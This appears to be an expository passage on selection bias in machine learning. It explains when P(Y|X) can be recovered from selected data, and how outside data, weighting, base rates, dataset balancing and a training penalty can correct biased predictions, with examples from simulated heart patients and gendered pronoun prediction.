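To correct a model's answer to an unspecified input, a developer needs the probability the model should have given. Developers often can't recover this probability from selected data, however many cases the data contain. They can use a theorem from 2014 to check whether recovery is possible, and the check requires only the causal diagram.

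### What selected data can recover

Bareinboim and colleagues call P(Y|X) recoverable if the diagram and the selected data together determine it. More precisely, any two populations that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data must also have the same P(Y|X). They prove that, without outside data or further assumptions,

P(Y|X) is recoverable if and only if S is independent of Y given X.

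In the diagram, this means that holding X fixed blocks every path between the selection node and the label.

One direction of the proof is short. If S is independent of Y given X, then learning that a case was selected doesn't change the probability of its label once the input is known, so

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, S=1)

The selected data contain the right-hand side, so a model trained on them learns the correct probabilities.

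The other direction requires showing that no method works when the condition fails. Suppose that 80% of the cases in a dataset have the label, whatever the input. Two different populations could have produced these data. In one, half of all people have the label, and selection admits 80% of them and 20% of the others. In the other, 80% of people have the label and selection is random. Nobody can tell from the dataset whether the correct probability is 50% or 80%.

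Both populations fit a diagram with an arrow from Y to S, because an arrow allows an effect but doesn't require one. In the supplement to their paper, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a similar pair of populations for every way a path between S and Y can stay open. When a long chain of variables connects Y to S, the two populations are nearly alike, but never identical. The theorem therefore shows whether an exact correction is possible, but when one isn't, the error can be large or tiny.

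### Applying the test to the diagrams

Selection that depends only on the input passes the test, because X blocks the path from S to Y. This is why data from the hospital that admitted people based on kidney stones alone still gave the correct probability of pneumonia.

Correction fails when selection depends only on the label. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that case-control studies select people this way, since researchers recruit people with a disease and, separately, people without it. Suppose a study has 100 people with a cancer, of whom 60 smoke, and 100 people without it, of whom 30 smoke. Two thirds of the smokers in the study have cancer, but only because the researchers chose to recruit equal numbers of people with and without it.

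One outside figure is enough to correct this. If 1% of the population has the cancer, the risk for a smoker is

0.60 × 0.01 / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.99) = 2%

The calculation works because the share of smokers among people with the cancer, and among people without it, is the same in the study as in the population. It would fail if smokers were also more willing to take part.

McMilin's diagram of the unspecified pronoun task, X ← W → S ← G → Y, fails the test too. Holding the text fixed doesn't block the last part of the diagram, S ← G → Y, since the text doesn't reveal the gender. McMilin reached the same conclusion and therefore decided to detect unspecified tasks instead of correcting the model's answers.

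But her diagram of the well-specified task also contains S ← G → Y. An arrow from gender to the text means only that the text carries some information about gender. The path stays open and P(Y|X) isn't recoverable unless the text fully determines gender, as the word "aunt" does.

The theorem therefore gives the same result for both of McMilin's tasks and for every version of her simulation, although selection barely changes the slope at γ = 1 and removes more than three quarters of it at γ = 0.5. The tasks differ in the size of the distortion, which has to be calculated or measured.

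### Adding data from outside the sample

When the test fails, data on people outside the sample may help. Suppose there is a set of variables C that, together with X, blocks every path between S and Y. If the selected data include C, and population data show how C varies with X, then Bareinboim and colleagues prove that

P(Y | x) = Σ P(Y | x, c, S=1) × P(c | x)

where the sum runs over all values c. The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the population.

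In the simulation of heart patients, doctors are more likely to test patients who have a warning sign that isn't in the model's input. Of 1,000 patients with the most normal ECG, 354 have the sign, and their risk of disease is 82%. The other 646 have a risk of 10%. Doctors test 319 of the patients with the sign but only 32 of those without it, so 91% of the tested patients have the sign and the average risk among them is 75%. If the hospital records the sign for everyone, an analyst can instead weight the two risks by each group's share of all 1,000 patients. This gives 35%, the correct figure for all patients with that ECG.

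This calculation requires the share of patients with this particular ECG who have the sign, so knowing how common the sign is in the whole hospital isn't enough. Estimating the effect of a treatment can be easier. If C also accounts for the common causes of treatment and outcome, and the treatment doesn't affect C, the analyst needs only the overall distribution of C, which is often available from a census.

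*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) applies this idea to Heckman's study of women's wages. His data included education, work experience, number of children and household assets for women with and without jobs. If such variables account for everything that affects both employment and wages, the effect of working hours on wages can be recovered. If an unrecorded influence on both remains, recovering the effect requires assumptions about the form of the equations. Heckman assumed that the relationships were linear and the unmeasured influences normally distributed.

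More recent work extends both approaches. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses a causal diagram to find which variables the outside data must include to correct experimental results. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) uses outside data in regression. Qiu and colleagues show that several earlier diagram-based rules are special cases of conditions on the possible distributions. Under some of these conditions, a treatment's effect can be calculated even if the outcome influenced selection.

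These methods are all consistent with the theorem, because each adds either data from outside the sample or an assumption about the population. The correction is only as good as that data or assumption.

### Weighting the tested patients

An analyst can also use outside information to weight the training data, so that cases from underrepresented groups count more. Schubert and colleagues tested this on simulated heart patients. They gave each tested patient the weight

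w = (1 − e) / e

where e is the patient's probability of being tested. This makes the tested patients resemble the untested ones. With the most normal ECG, a patient with the warning sign has a 90% chance of being tested and so gets a weight of 1/9. A patient without the sign has a 5% chance and gets a weight of 19. The 319 tested patients with the sign then count as 35 people and the 32 without it as about 610, which matches the untested group.

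Schubert and colleagues compared these weights with weights based on the ECG alone. They repeated the simulation ten times, each time with 30,000 patients for training and 30,000 for evaluation, and measured how well the models predicted disease among untested patients.

| Training method | AUC, untested patients | Mean squared error of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
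| Weights from the ECG alone | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights from the ECG and the warning sign | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| No weights, visible component only as the label | 0.638 | 0.214 |

The weights based on the ECG alone made no difference, because they are the same for all patients with the same ECG. Among patients with the most normal ECG, each tested patient counts as 1.85 people, but 91% of those tested still have the warning sign, so the model still learns a risk of 75%. Such weights can correct the mix of ECGs in the training data, but the bias is in the mix of patients who share an ECG.

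Weights that also used the warning sign removed the reversal. Training required the sign, but the model made its predictions from the ECG alone. Training on the visible component gave an equally good ranking but less accurate probabilities, because those probabilities leave out the unspecified cases.

This was a best case, because the simulation supplied the exact testing probabilities. In a real hospital, an analyst would have to estimate them from records that may omit a doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell. Large weights also make the results depend on very few people, such as the 32 patients who stand in for about 610. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, weighting cannot correct for the missing data.

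### Using the population base rate

Correcting a fully unspecified task is much simpler. Input and label are independent in the target population, so

P(Y | X) = P(Y)

The correct probability is the population base rate, whatever the input. The formula for outside data gives the same result if C is the person's gender. The probability of "she" is 1 among women and 0 among men. The text doesn't indicate gender, so half the people it could describe are women and the probability of "she" is 50%.

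The developer doesn't need to know the selection rates, or even which circumstance W caused the bias. Suppose a language model gives "he" a probability of 56% and "she" 24% in a sentence about 1853. A translation tool could keep the combined 80%, which depends on the well-specified part of the task, and split it evenly, so that "she" gets 40% in every year.

Adjusting only the overall share of women is not enough. In the biographical record from the earlier example, women make up 9% of the entries for 1900, 33% of those for 2000 and 23% of the total. Multiplying the odds of "woman" by the same factor in both years to bring the total to 50% would raise the share to 25% for 1900 and 63% for 2000. The odds would still be five times as high in 2000 as in 1900. The base rate has to replace the model's estimate for each year.

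The base rate can also correct one component of a label. In the heart simulation, 31.8% of patients have the unspecified component. Among tested patients without it, 5% of those with the most normal ECG have visible disease. This figure is unbiased because the warning sign is unrelated to visible disease in these patients. The total risk for patients with the most normal ECG is therefore 31.8% + 68.2% × 5%, or 35%, the same as before. This calculation doesn't use the warning sign, but it needs labels that separate the two components and an estimate of how common the unspecified component is among all patients.

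The main danger is applying the base rate to an input that contains evidence. If a tool wrongly treats "my aunt" as unspecified, it replaces a nearly certain "she" with a 50/50 guess. Avoiding this mistake requires knowledge of the subject.

### Can balancing the data remove the correlation?

Developers often try to remove a spurious correlation by balancing the training data, which means dropping or reweighting examples until the label is equally common with and without the suspicious feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that the result depends on the feature. A film's title is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, since changing the title wouldn't change the verdict. But the word "not" is relevant, since removing it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

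They find balancing effective for irrelevant features. If title and verdict are correlated only because of how the data came about, balancing removes the correlation. Balancing doesn't make a model equally accurate on examples with and without "not", and it shouldn't make the model ignore the word, because the word is part of the evidence.

McMilin disagrees about irrelevant features. She writes that balancing can't remove correlations like the one between the year and a teenager's gender, even though the year is irrelevant to gender. She bases this on the theorem that nothing done to the selected data will produce the correct P(Y|X) "without additional external data or assumptions".

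The biographical record has 1,000 men and 100 women for 1900, and 1,000 men and 500 women for 2000. If a developer keeps all the women but only 100 randomly chosen men for 1900 and 500 for 2000, women make up half the entries in each year. In McMilin's diagram, the text depends on the year and the pronoun depends on gender, so once year and gender are independent, text and pronoun are too. A model trained on these entries would assign "she" a probability of 50% in both years, which is correct.

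So balancing removes the correlation in her diagram, provided the developer has recorded both year and gender and balances gender within each year. Keeping 600 women and 600 men regardless of year would leave the shares at about 25% and 63%, as with the overall adjustment.

The theorem still holds, because the developer knew from outside the data that women make up half the population in every year. The record alone would fit a country where 9% of people were women in 1900 equally well. If the label were "soldier" instead of "woman", balancing it to 50% would create an error instead of removing one.

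Joshi and colleagues also rely on outside knowledge when they assume that a film's title doesn't affect the review's verdict. One of their examples involves selection. They suggest that search engines may return positive reviews for famous films, which would link fame and verdict in the results. They draw this as a common cause, while McMilin would probably draw it as a collider, but balancing works the same way in either case.

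McMilin's pessimism is easier to defend on practical grounds. She notes that rebalancing and retraining have become less practical for large language models. A web corpus rarely labels the gender of the people it describes, and balancing by year doesn't ensure balance by country, occupation or any other factor that may have affected who was written about. Balancing can also discard much of the data. Even in this small example, it removes 1,400 of 2,600 entries.

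### Penalising a model for using a known bias

Some methods leave the data alone and change the training objective. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, add a penalty when a model's predictions vary with a known bias variable B among cases that have the same true label. For example, a model that recognises waterbirds shouldn't give one waterbird a lower score than another because of the background. The aim is that

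Ŷ is independent of B given Y

where Ŷ is the prediction. The penalty uses a measure of dependence that also picks up nonlinear relationships. The model needs B during training but not afterwards.

Kavak and colleagues show that the same penalty works whether the bias comes from a common cause, from selection or from an intermediate variable. In one test of selection bias, they trained networks to predict the recorded sex of people in photographs, using a sample in which sex was correlated with skin tone. On unbiased test images, networks trained the ordinary way had a balanced accuracy of 0.744. One version of their method raised this to 0.860, compared with 0.904 for a network trained on unbiased data.

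However, they require a "counterfactually stable" effect, which is an effect of the label on the input, and through the input on the prediction, that remains when the bias changes. For example, being a waterbird affects what the photograph shows, whatever the background.

An unspecified task has no such effect. The gender of the teenager in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" does not affect the rest of the sentence, so once the model stops using the year, it has nothing left to predict from and can do no better than give the same answer for every year. Kavak and colleagues acknowledge that a constant prediction satisfies their condition without being informative.

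A constant prediction would remove the correlation, but the predicted probability would probably be wrong. For a model trained on the biographical record, the best-fitting constant prediction for "woman" is 23%, the share of women in the record. The penalty doesn't change this, since a constant 23% is as independent of the year as a constant 50%, so the developer would still have to supply the base rate.

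If the sentence mentions an aunt, there is a stable effect, and the penalty could help a model that still uses the year as a shortcut. For the penalty to work, the training data must include the bias variable, and every label must occur with every value of it, if only rarely. If all the waterbirds were on water, the method couldn't separate the bird from the background. In most of their experiments, Kavak and colleagues also chose the final models using unbiased validation data, which someone facing selection bias may not have.

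### Choosing a correction

Supplying the missing information is usually the best option. A translation tool can ask whether the person is a man or a woman, which settles the pronoun. For the heart patients, it is enough to add what the doctors knew when they chose whom to test, even if this doesn't settle the diagnosis. With the warning sign in the input, selection depends only on the input, so the theorem's condition holds. A model trained on tested patients would then correctly learn a risk of 82% with the sign and 10% without it. But the information has to be available whenever someone uses the model, and if doctors also responded to something unrecorded, some bias would remain.

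Weighting suits cases where the information is available for the training data but not when the model is used. An ambulance crew might have an ECG but no blood test results, while the hospital's past records contain both. Weighting also requires that the records include untested patients and that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested.

When a task is known to be unspecified, the base rate is the right answer. Using it can stop a translation tool from favouring "he" in older texts, but because it is the same for everyone, a doctor can't use it to decide which of two patients to see first.

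When an analyst knows the selection rates only roughly, the odds rule gives a range of probabilities. Suppose a model trained on the record gives "woman" a probability of 9% in 1900, and historians think that women were between 5% and 20% as likely as men to get an entry. The corrected probability then lies between 33% and 67%. A range that wide doesn't justify choosing either pronoun, so the tool should offer both or decline to guess. For a patient with chest pain, declining means reporting that the ECG is inconclusive and leaving the decision about further tests to a doctor who knows the symptoms.
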